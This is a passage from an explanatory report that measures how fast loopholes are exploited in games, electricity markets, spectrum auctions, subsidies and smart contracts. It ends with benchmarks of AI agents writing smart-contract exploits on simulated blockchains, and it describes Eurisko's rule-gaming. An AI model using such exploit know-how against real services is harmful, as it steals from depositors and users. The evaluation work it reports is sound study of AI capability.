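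Most of the old designs were now illegal or useless, but the general lessons still applied. One was that the best choice is usually near an extreme but not at it. The 1981 fleet had 96 ships when the limit was 100. Under the new rules, this lesson led Eurisko to a ship with almost no defences. Most of the 1982 fleet was fast and unarmoured, nearly the opposite of the 1981 fleet, and the experienced players jeered at it as they had at the first. It won, and the last opponent again resigned without firing.

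The organisers had closed the loopholes from 1981, but Lenat and his program still had what they had learned about finding them. Lenat stayed away after the organisers, by his account to Johnson, asked him not to compete again and said they would end the tournaments if he won in 1983.

### EVE Online: a loophole found before launch

Online games run all year and have far more participants. In the space game EVE Online, players trade, manufacture and fight in a shared economy with its own currency, ISK. On 22 May 2012 the game's developer, CCP Games, released the Inferno expansion, which changed factional warfare, where players enlist on opposing sides. To encourage fighting, CCP began to reward kills with loyalty points according to the value of what the victim lost. Players could spend the points on goods and sell those for ISK.

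CCP's new rule based payouts for destroyed items on their average market price over a recent period. CCP Games' *The FW Exploit 2012* (2012) explains how players abused this. They bought a rarely traded item at an inflated price to raise its average, loaded it into a ship, and destroyed the ship with their own second character on the opposing side. They then collected a payout for a loss that had cost them little.

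Aryth (2012), one of the five players involved, gives the arithmetic of an earlier version in *Goons 4x4ing through the Sandbox*. The players bought datacores, a research item, for 25 points and 25,000 ISK each. CCP valued a datacore at 317,000 ISK, and the formula awarded one point per 10,000 ISK destroyed, so destroying a datacore earned about 32 points. A separate bug also awarded points for cargo that survived the explosion, which the players could collect and blow up again. With that bug, each datacore earned 63.5 points, a surplus of 38.5.

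CCP soon fixed the bug. The surplus fell to about 7 points, worth roughly 14,000 ISK at the group's selling price, which no longer covered the 25,000 ISK spent. The group then traded a nearly worthless item among themselves to work out how CCP calculated average prices. Once they had inflated the price of an unused item from the loyalty store, they could get points for 81 ISK each, compared with the 2,000 ISK they had been selling them for.

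Aryth's group found the basic flaw before the system went live. CCP had published the formula in a blog post, and the players modelled it in a spreadsheet, which was worth doing because the system would soon give real rewards. They couldn't test much of it on the public test server, so they waited and started on the day of the release.

The claim that players began using the exploit on release day comes from Aryth's boastful account. CCP says the players used the exploit for about two weeks before reporting it, but Aryth's post appeared on 21 June, 30 days after the release. CCP may have been counting only the period of heaviest use, after its first fix. It also adjusted some prices by hand on 21 June (CCP Navigator, 2012, *Recent exploit discovered with Factional Warfare Loyalty Points*). CCP later changed how the system calculated value.

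The players put their gains at five trillion ISK, according to Engadget, though CCP told Prima Games that it had not verified the total. CCP confiscated the profit but left the accounts open because the players had come forward. It also paid its usual reward to the player who made the report.

In EVE Online, players exploited a bug in player-owned starbases for years. The bug let reactors produce materials that should not have existed. CCP Games' *Update regarding the Starbase exploit* reported that old databases showed players using it since at least January of that year. A fuller investigation traced its economic effects back to 2005, years earlier than the first restored data had shown, and valued the output at 6.7 trillion ISK, according to Engadget's *CCP Games releases findings on EVE starbase exploit investigation* (2009). More than 200 reactors were involved. *War makes thieves and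 peace hangs them* (CCP Lilith, 2009) attributes the exploit to a relatively small number of players.

### Diablo III: a loophole found within hours

In Blizzard's game Diablo III, players could trade through two auction houses, one using the game's gold and the other real money. Patch 1.0.8 raised the stack size for gold on the real-money auction house from 1 million to 10 million, a last-minute change according to BlizzPro's *Diablo 3 Auction House Fixed, Banned Accounts, and Proceeds to Charity*. The patch came out a week before a follow-up on 14 May 2013, according to Diablo Wiki's *Patch 1.0.8a*, so its release date was 7 May.

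The larger amounts exposed an integer overflow, according to Game Developer's *Diablo III economy broken by an integer overflow bug*. In an integer overflow, a program stores the wrong value because a number is too large for the space set aside for it. In the simplified example in HotHardware's *Blizzard Slams Door On Gold Dupe Bug*, a player offered 10 million gold for sale, cancelled, got 20 million back, and could then repeat the process.

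Players found a gold duplication bug in Diablo 3 within 18 hours of the patch that introduced it, according to PC Gamer's *New Diablo 3 patch goes live, brings with it gold duping bug*. This is an upper limit, since nobody published the time of the first duplication. Some players broadcast the method live, and others copied it. Players created trillions of gold and bought up rare items, some of which they resold for real money.

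Blizzard noticed the bug within hours of the release, GamesBeat's *Diablo III patch glitch results in gold duping that breaks auction house* reported, and closed both auction houses. It reopened them after cutting the limit back to 1 million, according to Softpedia's *Diablo III Auction Houses Back Online*. The follow-up patch restored the 10 million limit. Blizzard banned accounts and confiscated gold rather than undo everyone's progress since the patch, The Escapist reported. In the statement reproduced in PureDiablo's *Blizzard's Official Statement on Diablo 3 Auction House Duping*, production director John Hight said only a small number of players had exploited the bug.

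### Why tradable currency and large numbers shorten the interval

Larson could use his knowledge of the light patterns on only one show, and only if the producers picked him. A Diablo III player could duplicate gold repeatedly, spend it on anything in the game, and sell the purchases for dollars. A tradable currency makes a flaw in one part of a game valuable even to people who have no interest in that part. Aryth called factional warfare "unfun" but studied it because loyalty points could be turned into ISK.

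A larger player base finds flaws sooner, even if no individual searches harder. Suppose a player stumbles on a particular flaw once in every 100,000 hours of play, on average. With ten people playing at any time, the first discovery takes about 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months, while with 100,000 it takes about an hour. The expected wait is 1/(Np) hours, where N is the number of people playing and p is each player's chance of finding the flaw per hour.

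This effect is weaker when players repeat each other's attempts, but a larger population is more likely to include a few people who are exceptionally good at searching for loopholes. Most EVE players would never have built a spreadsheet of the loyalty-point formula, but only one group needed to build one.

A tradable reward also gives people who find a loophole a reason to keep it secret, as Cash WinFall's shared prizes did. CCP took years to notice the starbase bug, even though its reward was tradable and the player population was large. The Diablo III bug came to light quickly partly because players showed it off to an audience.

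### Loopholes present at launch and loopholes opened by updates

An update can open a loophole in a system that has run safely for years, so a system's age is a poor guide to the safety of its latest rule. Participants already have accounts, money and experience with the rest of the rules, and they can read what changed in the release notes. Larson first had to take an interest in a new show and get onto it, whereas Aryth's group had its characters and stockpiles ready on the day of the update.

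The loopholes opened by updates have short intervals in the table, but there are only three, and two come from game economies. The sports intervals are short for a different reason, since they depended on when the score or schedule made the trick useful. The starbase bug is missing from the table because its launch date is unclear.

| When the loophole appeared | Case | Interval measured | Length | How good are the dates? |
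|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | *Press Your Luck*, 1983–84 | first broadcast to first known use | 243 days | both days known |
| At launch | Traveller, 1981 | start of search to first use | about a month | computer time stamps and tournament weekend |
| At launch | Olympic badminton, 2012 | start of event to first known use | 3 days | both days known |
| At launch | Barbados v Grenada, 1994 | trick becomes useful to first use | 4 minutes | match minutes known |
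| By an update | Traveller, 1982 | final rules to first use | about a week, after a draft five months earlier | Lenat's recollection; draft file dated |
| By an update | EVE Online, 2012 | release to first use | same day | release day known; use from a participant's account |
| By an update | Diablo III, 2013 | release to first known use | under 18 hours | upper limit from press reports |

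## How fast have markets, auctions and subsidies been gamed?

Blizzard noticed the Diablo III gold bug within hours and closed its auction houses. Governments that run markets or subsidies can seldom react like that, because homes need electricity while officials investigate, and firms promised 20 years of payments may sue if the payments stop. In public schemes, it helps to measure separately how long participants took to start gaming the rules, how long the authority then took to notice, and how long it took to change the rule.

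### Enron in California's electricity market

California opened its wholesale electricity market in 1998. A power exchange ran daily auctions, and a separate grid operator, the California Independent System Operator (California ISO), kept the lines from overloading. When traders scheduled more power along a line than it could carry, the grid operator paid others to schedule power in the opposite direction, which cancelled part of the flow.

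Enron, a Texas energy company, collected these payments without relieving any congestion. In a scheme its traders called Death Star, they scheduled power against the congested direction, then sent the same amount back to its starting point over lines outside the grid operator's control, where the operator could not see it. If the congestion payment was $20 per megawatt-hour and the return trip cost $5, Enron would earn $15 per megawatt-hour for sending power in a circle. Another scheme, Ricochet, avoided California's price cap. Traders bought power in the state, passed it to a partner outside the state and sold it back as an import, to which the cap did not apply.

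Enron's lawyers described both schemes in a memo of 6 December 2000, which shows that Enron was using them within 32 months of the market opening. The memo is among the records in *Western Energy Crisis Settlements*, from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity markets in the United States. Enron had already tested the rules in May 1999, when it scheduled 2,900 megawatts over a line that could carry 15, forcing the grid operator to rearrange supplies at short notice. The power exchange investigated, and Enron paid $25,000.

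FERC ordered its own investigation into manipulation on 13 February 2002 (Gelinas, 2003, *Final Report on Price Manipulation in Western Markets*), 14 months after the memo, when the worst of the crisis was already over. FERC (2020) describes the market as working well until May 2000, when a drought had cut the supply of cheap hydropower. FERC staff concluded that the shortage, inadequate infrastructure and flawed rules made the manipulation possible, and that the manipulation then prolonged the crisis and made it more costly. The schemes probably earned much less before the shortage, so Enron had less reason to look for them in the market's first two years.

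It is debatable whether these strategies exploited loopholes. FERC (2020), summarizing its staff's findings, says that many of them broke anti-gaming provisions in the market's rules. But a clause that bans gaming makes the use of any loophole a violation, so the test used for Cash WinFall, whether the money would still arrive if everyone obeyed the rules, gives no useful answer here. Asking whether the trader lied is more useful. FERC staff found that many of Enron's strategies relied on false information, and Death Star worked only because the grid operator was mistaken about where the power was going.

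### JPMorgan's make-whole payments

In 2005 Congress responded to Enron's schemes by giving FERC broad power to punish manipulation. Five years later, JPMorgan began exploiting a different part of California's rules. JPMorgan admitted the facts set out in FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), but neither admitted nor denied breaking the law.

If a plant that the grid operator selects loses money at market prices, the operator covers the difference with a make-whole payment. For example, if a plant bids $50 per megawatt-hour and the market price is $30, the owner receives an extra $20 per megawatt-hour.

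In January 2010 JPMorgan took over the bidding for two gas-fired plants at Huntington Beach. They cost about $45 per megawatt-hour to run, while market prices averaged $30 to $35, so the grid operator rarely selected them and they lost money for eight months. In September the bank changed its bids:

1. It asked $90 per megawatt-hour, twice the cost, for each plant's minimum output, the lowest level at which the plant could run reliably. The rules allowed this.
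2. It asked minus $30 for everything above the minimum, which meant that it offered to pay the grid operator to take the power.
3. The operator's software weighed the two prices together. For example, 91 megawatt-hours at $90 and another 100 at minus $30 average out at about $27, so the plant looked cheap and the software selected it for the next day.
4. When the day came, the bank priced the extra power slightly above the going rate. The operator often turned the plant down to its minimum output, for which it now owed $90.

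On 22 September 2010, one of the plants earned $71,962 in the market and cost $106,567 to run. Make-whole payments of $159,987 turned that loss into a profit of $125,382. In October the traders sent executives a forecast of $1.5 billion to $2 billion in profit through 2018, which assumed the method would keep working for all the bank's plants in California.

Staff at the grid operator first identified the suspicious bidding in January 2011, according to California ISO's *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers* (2013). The bidding had started about four months earlier. On 25 March the operator asked FERC to change the rule, and FERC backdated its approval so that nobody could profit while the request was pending.

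JPMorgan then turned to other rules. In April it began to exploit the boundary between one day's auction and the next. It bid minus $30 for the last hours of a day so that its plants would be running at midnight. For the next two hours, when the market price was about $12, it asked $999. Power plants take time to slow down, so the software bought their power at $999 in the meantime.

Between September 2010 and November 2012, the bank used 12 such strategies in California and the Midwest, and it started 10 of them after FERC's enforcement staff had begun investigating. The grid operators had to ask for five urgent rule changes. The traders could search for strategies quickly because a daily report showed them which bids had succeeded and at what price. FERC's staff concluded that the traders could usually predict what the software would pay, because they tested strategies and checked the results.

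Some of the strategies failed. In January 2011 JPMorgan made very attractive offers in California for every third hour and charged high prices for the hours between, when its plants could not shut down fast enough to be left out. On 16 February it tried a similar pattern in the Midwest, but the software there blocked make-whole payments during the transitions between these hours, and the bank lost $139,000 in a day. An earlier attempt in the Midwest would have brought in about $2.5 million for $123,000 worth of gas, but an employee of the grid operator overrode the software. In July 2013 the bank agreed to pay $410 million to settle the case.

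### Messages in the last three digits of a bid

In 1994 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began auctioning radio licences for mobile phone services and other uses. Bidding ran in rounds and stayed open on every licence until nobody wanted to raise any bid. After each round, the FCC published all the bids with the bidders' names. It also banned bidders from discussing strategy with each other, because rivals who agreed to divide the licences could all pay the Treasury less.

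Bidders found a way to communicate through the bids themselves. The FCC had given every local market a number from 1 to 493, and bidders chose their prices to the dollar, so they could refer to a market in the last three digits of a bid. This cost almost nothing, since prices often ran into the millions.

*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) reconstructs several exchanges from an auction that ran from August 1996 to January 1997. In one, the phone companies US West and McLeod both wanted Rochester, Minnesota (market 378). In round 59, US West bid $313,378 for Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod held the high bid, using the last three digits to show McLeod that the bid was retaliation over Rochester. McLeod had to raise its bid by $58,000, to $345,000, to retake Waterloo, but it bid for Rochester again. US West then bid $62,378 for Marshalltown, another of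 McLeod's markets, and raised its bid for Rochester, after which McLeod gave up on Rochester.

The first use of such codes probably came much earlier. The FCC's first auction of these mobile licences began on 5 December 1994 and lasted a little over three months. *Feds Probe Bid Rigging Claim* (Gregson, 1997) reported that Mercury, a company accused of coded bidding in the later auction, told the FCC that bidders had used trailing digits countless times in the earlier ones. Mercury had an obvious reason to say the practice was common, but an auction analyst, Taylor Simmons, agreed. Simmons added that some bidders just liked to end every bid with a lucky number. GTE ended its bids with 483 because those keys spell GTE on a telephone, so an odd ending is not enough to identify a signal.

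A rival, High Plains Wireless, complained about Mercury's bids in mid-December 1996. The FCC told all bidders that it had reached no conclusion and urged them to check that they were following the rules. The Justice Department was investigating by April 1997. It sued three bidders on 10 November 1998, as described in its *United States v. Omnipoint Corp* (1998).

By then the FCC had already changed its bidding software to block the codes, according to RCR Wireless' *Carriers Say DOJ Consent Decrees Overpublicized Lawsuit Filings*. The FCC introduced the new system in an October 1997 auction. Bidders now raise the price by one to nine fixed steps and cannot choose the digits.

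It is hard to tell how much the codes cost the Treasury. Cramton and Schwartz, who had advised the Justice Department on the case, identified six regular signallers among 153 bidders. The six won about 40 percent of the spectrum, measured by population covered. For two of the three types of licence, they paid $2.50 per person covered, while the other bidders paid $4.34. But where a signal had driven a rival away, the winning price was not noticeably lower than in similar markets. Cramton and Schwartz suspect that bidders signalled mostly in the markets they fought over hardest, which would hide the effect, and that the threat of retaliation kept prices down elsewhere. The six may also have paid less because they were shrewder bidders in general.

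*Preventing Collusion between Firms in Auctions* (Salmon, 2003) reports that after more than 30 FCC auctions, nobody had identified more than a negligible loss from collusion, except possibly in the 1996–97 auction. Salmon, a former FCC economist, credits the large number of bidders more than the rules. In one auction, a company seeking one of three nationwide licences tried to signal to its rivals through a repeating pattern of bids. They appeared to ignore it for 15 rounds, and the company paid 20 to 27 percent more than the other winners did for identical licences. Bidders had quickly found a way to signal, but signalling did little for them unless their rivals cooperated.

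### Carbon credits for destroying waste gas

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, factories in some countries could earn carbon credits by destroying it. One credit stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide. A tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate roughly 12,000 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide, so destroying it earned about 12,000 credits.

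The price of a credit peaked above €24 in 2008, while destruction cost less than €1 per credit, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*. At those prices, a factory could destroy a tonne of HFC-23 for at most €12,000 and sell the credits for €288,000. Öko-Institut, a German research institute, puts the technical cost at under €0.10 per credit. Michael Wara of Stanford calculated in 2007 that manufacturers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant.

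The loophole was that a factory could produce extra waste gas and be paid to destroy it. Buyers also overpaid, but a high price isn't a loophole when the factory destroys gas it would otherwise have released.

The clearest evidence comes from three Russian projects studied in Schneider and Kollmuss's *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (2015). The projects earned carbon credits for destroying two waste gases, HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6). They began to earn credits in 2008, and by 2013 the plants' output of waste gas had risen dramatically, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. All three projects sharply increased the amounts they destroyed in 2011. In The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*, Kollmuss says that the HFC-23 increase came as soon as the plants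 could gain credits from it, but that researchers cannot prove fraud. Demand for refrigerants does not easily explain a simultaneous jump in both gases. The study came out in August 2015, about four years after the jump. The European Union had already stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in its carbon market in May 2013.

The evidence is more mixed for the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), the part of the treaty that covered projects in developing countries. Nineteen HFC-23 projects received more than 540 million credits, about a third of all the CDM had issued. Schneider's earlier study, *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it, which suggests that some adjusted their output to the payments.

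However, a later study covered by Carbon Pulse found that some plants had received too many credits because they had raised production in 2001–2004, the years that set their baseline, while other projects had received too few. The two errors may have cancelled out. If so, some factories may have gamed the scheme, but there is little good evidence that its HFC-23 credits were inflated overall. Given the dates, some factories may also have started gaming before the CDM had paid anyone, as Aryth's group did when it planned for EVE Online's new rules. Rising output in those years is only weak evidence of this, because a factory could have expanded simply to sell more refrigerant.

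### Northern Ireland's heat subsidy

Northern Ireland opened its Renewable Heat Incentive in November 2012 to encourage businesses to replace oil and gas heating with wood-burning boilers and other renewable sources. It promised to pay owners for every unit of heat they produced, for 20 years.

In the affair the press called "cash for ash", the subsidy was higher than the cost of the fuel. Suppose the fuel for a kilowatt-hour of heat costs 4 pence and the subsidy is 6 pence. A 99-kilowatt boiler that runs day and night for a year produces about 867,000 kilowatt-hours and earns its owner about £17,000 after fuel costs, even if all the heat goes out of an open window.

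Northern Ireland borrowed its scheme's design from Great Britain but left out a safeguard called tiering. The British scheme paid the full rate only up to a certain amount of heat per boiler each year and a much lower rate after that, so owners had little to gain from running a boiler all year. Patrick Coghlin, who chaired the public inquiry, said that consultants should have recommended tiering and that the department in charge failed to correct the mistake (BBC News, 2020). Without tiering, owners had a reason to produce heat "whether there was a need for it or not". *Cash-for-ash report paints devastating picture of NICS failings* (Dunton, 2020) reports that officials also left out the British scheme's budget controls. Massachusetts had similarly opened a lottery with a flaw that bettors already knew from Michigan.

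Nobody has dated the first use of the loophole in Northern Ireland's RHI scheme. In autumn 2013, less than a year after the launch, a businesswoman warned the department that the scheme encouraged people to waste heat and that some were already doing so. The Jersey Evening Post's *Timeline of the key events in Northern Ireland's flawed RHI scheme* (2020) states that a whistleblower had written to the minister in charge, Arlene Foster. Officials did not introduce tiered payments until November 2015, and applications surged just before the change. They suspended the scheme in February 2016.

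The subsidy bill came to £490 million, but that figure includes payments for heat that people needed. A farmer who kept a poultry shed a little warmer because heat had become cheap was responding to the subsidy much as its designers might have expected. Heat meters can't distinguish that farmer from someone heating an empty building. The inquiry blamed the failure on an accumulation of errors by ministers, advisers and officials, and ruled out corruption or malice as the cause, according to Global Government Forum's *Inquiry pulls out lessons from Northern Ireland's energy scheme scandal*.

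### Did officials take longer than participants?

| Case | Start to first known gaming | First known gaming to notice | Notice to rule change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron's schemes, California | at most 32 months | at least 14 months, to FERC's investigation | over three years, to the 2005 law |
| JPMorgan, California | eight months, from its first bids with the plants | about four months | about two months |
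| US spectrum auctions | about three months, if Mercury was right | about 21 months, to the rival's complaint | about ten months |
| Waste gas, Russia | about three years, from the first credits | about four years, to the published study | the EU had acted two years before the study |
| Heat subsidy, Northern Ireland | under a year | unknown; the warning is the first evidence | about two years |

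In the Enron case in California, the spectrum auctions and Northern Ireland, it took longer to notice and repair the problem than it had taken participants to start exploiting it. JPMorgan's first strategy was an exception, taking eight months to appear and about six more to be repaired. The Russian projects don't fit the comparison well, because the European Union's ban was not a response to the study.

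These five cases were chosen because somebody investigated them, so they probably exaggerate how slow officials are. When a regulator spots and closes a loophole in the first week, there is usually no public inquiry or economics paper about it. It is also uncertain when officials noticed each loophole. Mercury argued that FCC staff could not have missed the trailing digits in the earlier auctions. If that is right, they noticed much sooner than the table suggests and did nothing.

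The grid operator caught JPMorgan quickly partly because its monitoring staff could see every bid, and because JPMorgan was collecting a payment that was supposed to be occasional. The operator could also close a loophole while the rule change was still awaiting approval. In Northern Ireland, officials wanted businesses to install boilers and produce renewable heat, so early signs of gaming looked like success. The managers of Cash WinFall had also mistaken signs of gaming in their ticket sales for success.

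## How fast are flaws in blockchain finance exploited?

A smart contract is a program, stored on a blockchain, that holds money and pays it out when somebody sends the right instructions. For example, a lending service may be a set of contracts that take deposits, make loans and sell a borrower's collateral if its price falls. Anyone can use a contract without asking permission, and anyone can inspect its code, often in the original source. Payments go through within seconds or minutes, and usually nobody can reverse them.

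These features make smart contracts unusually good for measuring how fast people find loopholes. The blockchain publicly records when a contract goes live and when each later transaction happens, so the dates don't depend on anyone's memory. The reward is immediate, and attackers often need little money of their own because they can use a flash loan, in which a contract lends a huge sum on condition that it is repaid within the same transaction. The second loophole in Cash WinFall took more than a million dollars to exploit, but a flash loan can remove that kind of barrier.

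Draining a contract is often a crime, but it counts as using a loophole here if the contract's code allowed the payment. Stealing an operator's password does not count, though lists of blockchain attacks usually include both.

### The gap before the first theft

The survey *SoK* covers 181 incidents on the Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain blockchains from 30 April 2018 to 30 April 2022, with losses of at least $3.24 billion. About 12 percent of the incidents involved stolen keys or wallets rather than loopholes.

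Attackers often write their own smart contract to carry out the theft, because it can perform many steps in a single transaction that either succeeds completely or has no effect. In 103 of the attacks (56 percent), the attacker deployed this contract some time before first using it to steal. Defenders could in principle have used that time to read the contract and protect the money. The delay averaged about an hour for attacks that exploited flawed financial designs rather than coding mistakes. The longest delay in the survey was about 25 days.

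The gap between deploying an attacking contract and stealing the funds can be much shorter than the time the flaw has existed. Suppose a lending contract opens in January with a flaw that someone finds in May. They deploy an attacking contract at noon on 3 June and steal the deposits at one o'clock. The gap is one hour, but the flaw had been exploitable for five months and took about four to find.

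More recent attacks also left defenders little time. *LookAhead* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) collected 375 attacking contracts used between April 2020 and July 2024. In over 60 percent of the attacks, at least 100 seconds passed between the contract's deployment and the attack. In the July 2023 attack that took more than $3 million from the service Conic Finance, the gap was 36 seconds.

Operators responded much more slowly than that. Of the 87 services in *SoK*'s sample that lost money and had an emergency pause, only one used it within an hour of the start of the incident. 25 had used it within six hours, and 36 still had not after two days. Some services cannot repair their code quickly even after they notice a problem, as happened at the lending service Compound in 2021.

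### How old are contracts when attackers break them?

Few studies measure the time from deployment to attack. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with the AI company Anthropic, measured it for 48 contracts exploited after 1 January 2025 to see whether older contracts suffered larger thefts. They found almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.195, or −0.042 on logarithmic scales). Contracts of all ages suffered large thefts. One, belonging to the lending service Resupply, lost $9.6 million when it was 0.1 days (roughly two hours) old. The size of a theft depended mainly on how much money the contract held.

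All 48 of those contracts were exploited, so we can't use them to estimate how long a typical contract lasts. Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *All Your Tokens are Belong to Us*, also looked at flawed contracts that attackers had not exploited. They wrote a program that searches for one type of flaw, in which a contract fails to check an address that a user supplies. They ran it on more than five million Ethereum contracts and confirmed the flaw in 348 with published source code.

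Sun and colleagues then examined the 50 flawed contracts with the most transactions and found that attackers had exploited three. The other 47 are censored cases, because their flaws were public and usable but nobody had exploited them yet. Sun and colleagues suspect that most held too little money to attract attackers, or that attackers were waiting for them to hold more. Apparently, a flaw can go unexploited for a long time if there is little to steal.

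An attacker took $8.2 million from a Visor Finance contract in December 2021, less than three months after it was deployed. An Anyswap contract lasted 210 days before it was exploited. Sun and colleagues conclude that attackers tend to wait for dozens of days after deployment so that they can take more, but a few cases are weak evidence for this. Their warning system recorded a much faster attack. It flagged a contract at 6:10 on 18 May 2023, and an attacker took about $30,000 from it at 7:41. The system checked contracts as they were deployed, so this one was probably new.

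At the other extreme, attackers exploited flaws in two well-known services in 2025 that had run for years. In July, an attacker took roughly $42 million from the first version of GMX, a trading service, according to Rekt's *Cutting Corners*. That version had opened in September 2021, and GMX had since launched a replacement. The flaw was a form of reentrancy, in which a contract lets someone call it again before it has finished updating its records. Programmers had known about this type since at least June 2016, when an attacker used it against The DAO, an investment fund.

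In November 2025, another attacker stole more than $120 million from Balancer, an exchange, by exploiting an error in how its contracts rounded numbers. Balancer had launched the affected version in May 2021, although it added the affected type of pool later. Professional auditors had reviewed both GMX's and Balancer's code. These cases suggest that people don't always find profitable loopholes quickly, even when a service holds large sums and its code is public.

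| Case | Interval measured | Length | How good are the dates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resupply, 2025 | deployment to attack | 0.1 days | from blockchain records, rounded |
| The DAO, 2016 | launch to attack | 48 days | both days known |
| Visor Finance, 2021 | deployment to attack | under 3 months | attack day known |
| Anyswap | deployment to attack | 210 days | given as a number of days |
| GMX, first version, 2025 | launch of service to attack | nearly 4 years | both months known |
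| Balancer, second version, 2025 | launch of service to attack | about 4½ years | upper limit, since the affected pools came later |

The age of a service can also overstate how long a flaw existed before it was exploited. Resupply had been open for about three months when it added a market that an attacker emptied within hours. The loophole came with an update, as in EVE Online and Diablo III.

### How quickly attackers copy each other

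Once someone exploits a flaw, the theft is public, and others can look for contracts with the same code. Developers often start a new service by copying an existing one, and they copy its flaws too.

On 19 May 2021, an attacker took $45 million from PancakeBunny, an investment service on BNB Smart Chain. Over the next two weeks, attackers used a similar method on Autoshark, MerlinLab and PancakeHunny, three services derived from PancakeBunny. *SoK* takes the 15-day spread of the attacks as a sign that attackers did not yet have automatic tools for finding and attacking copies.

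Copying was much faster on 20 July 2023, when the thefts from Utopia and FFIST took place seven hours apart. Both tokens had a function that was supposed to give tiny amounts to random addresses, but an attacker could predict the addresses and use the function to distort the token's price. *DeFiScreener* argues that auditors could have prevented the second theft by checking for the same function straight after the first. Two episodes are too few to establish that copying had sped up, and this one involved much simpler code than the earlier one.

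Earlier attacks also came in bursts. In *The Eye of Horus*, Ferreira Torres, Iannillo and colleagues (2021) searched Ethereum's history up to May 2020 and identified 1,888 attacked contracts. Most attacks seemed to cluster on single days, and they suspect that attackers searched the blockchain for similar contracts and attacked them all at once. The two attacks on digital wallets made by the company Parity account for 600 of the contracts. The total is somewhat inflated because more than half of the contracts were counted for mishandling failed payments, which left money stuck but not necessarily stolen.

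Attackers do not always exploit a flaw soon after it becomes public. A flaw in the exchange Uniswap had been public for a year when attackers used it on 18 April 2020. The flaw could be exploited only with certain tokens, so knowing about it was not enough. The attackers made 525 transactions over three and a half hours and gained about $232,000. Almost exactly 24 hours after that attack began, attackers used the same token and a similar flaw against the lending service Lendf.me and borrowed tokens worth $25.2 million. They started returning the money later that day.

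The year between the flaw's disclosure and the Uniswap attack is a time-to-exploit. The day between the two attacks measures how fast the idea spread. Neither interval measures how long it took to discover the flaw.

### Bitcoin Cash's difficulty rule

In 2017, miners exploited a rule in the digital currency Bitcoin Cash. The software ran as written, but the rule created incentives that caused the trouble.

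Miners of Bitcoin and similar currencies compete to solve a computing puzzle. The winner adds the next block of transactions to the blockchain and receives new coins. The software adjusts the puzzle's difficulty so that blocks arrive about every ten minutes. Bitcoin does this every 2,016 blocks, or about every two weeks.

Bitcoin Cash split from Bitcoin on 1 August 2017 and inherited its mining difficulty. Its developers feared that few miners would follow and that blocks would almost stop, so they added an emergency rule that cut the difficulty by 20 percent whenever six blocks took more than 12 hours. The cuts could repeat, and ten in a row would leave the difficulty at about 11 percent of its starting level. There was no emergency rule for raising it, so increases had to wait for the regular adjustment.

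The same machines could mine either currency, which created a cycle:

1. Miners left Bitcoin Cash when Bitcoin paid better, and blocks slowed down.
2. The emergency rule cut the difficulty until Bitcoin Cash became the more profitable of the two.
3. Miners returned and produced blocks far faster than one every ten minutes.
4. The regular adjustment raised the difficulty, and the miners left again.

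For example, if the difficulty is a quarter of what it should be for the miners who return, a block takes two and a half minutes. The next 2,016 blocks take three and a half days instead of two weeks, and the miners collect new coins at four times the planned rate.

By about 20 August, less than three weeks after launch, Bitcoin Cash was more profitable to mine than Bitcoin, and a large share of miners switched to it. In later cycles, many switched within hours of a change in difficulty. Miners already compared the returns on different currencies as part of their business, so they did not have to look for a loophole. The developers replaced the difficulty rule on 13 November, 104 days after launch.

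Much of this was ordinary adaptation to price, with miners choosing whichever currency paid better each day. The rule worked as intended in the first days, when the new currency needed miners. The loophole was the cycle as a whole, which issued coins ahead of schedule and gave large miners a reason to leave on purpose so that the difficulty would fall. It is hard to tell how many left for that reason, because they looked the same as miners who left for better pay elsewhere.

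### How well do AI agents exploit smart contracts?

AI agents, meaning language models that can run programs and act on the results, could shorten all these intervals. Researchers test them on private copies of a blockchain, so the agents cannot take real money.

Xiao and colleagues built SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent had up to an hour to find a flaw in a given contract and write a working exploit. With eight attempts per contract, 207 contracts (51 percent) were exploited by at least one of ten models.

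The models' training data may have included accounts of the older attacks, so Xiao and colleagues looked separately at attacks that happened after each model's training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model, exploited 13 of the 20 contracts in this group. Over a year, the success rate of the best agents on recent attacks rose from 2 percent to about 56 percent, and the value they could have taken doubled every 1.3 months. The doubling time is less reliable than the success rate, because two contracts made up 92 percent of the value.

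All 405 contracts were known to have flaws. In a more realistic test on 3 October 2025, Xiao and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 once each on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both models found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's run cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, so its profit was about $109 per flaw.

Four days later, a real attacker independently used one of those flaws to take about $1,000. The contract had been deployed between April and October, so it was between a week and about six months old when it was attacked. The agent's four-day lead is a rare direct comparison between an AI system and a human attacker searching for the same flaw, but it is a single case, and the attacker may have known about the flaw earlier and waited.

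In February 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, a benchmark of 117 serious flaws from 40 security audits. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0 percent at exploiting flaws, while GPT-5, released about six months earlier, scored 33.3 percent. The agents worked on a blank test blockchain without the balances and connections of a live service. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, found that at least four flaws labelled high severity could not be exploited in practice.

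*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) reports a very different result from a stricter test. The test used 22 real attacks from after mid-February 2026, too recent for any of the models to have seen. For each attack, five agents received a copy of the blockchain from just before it happened. None of the 110 attempts made a profit, even though the best agent in a separate detection test identified 65 percent of the flaws.

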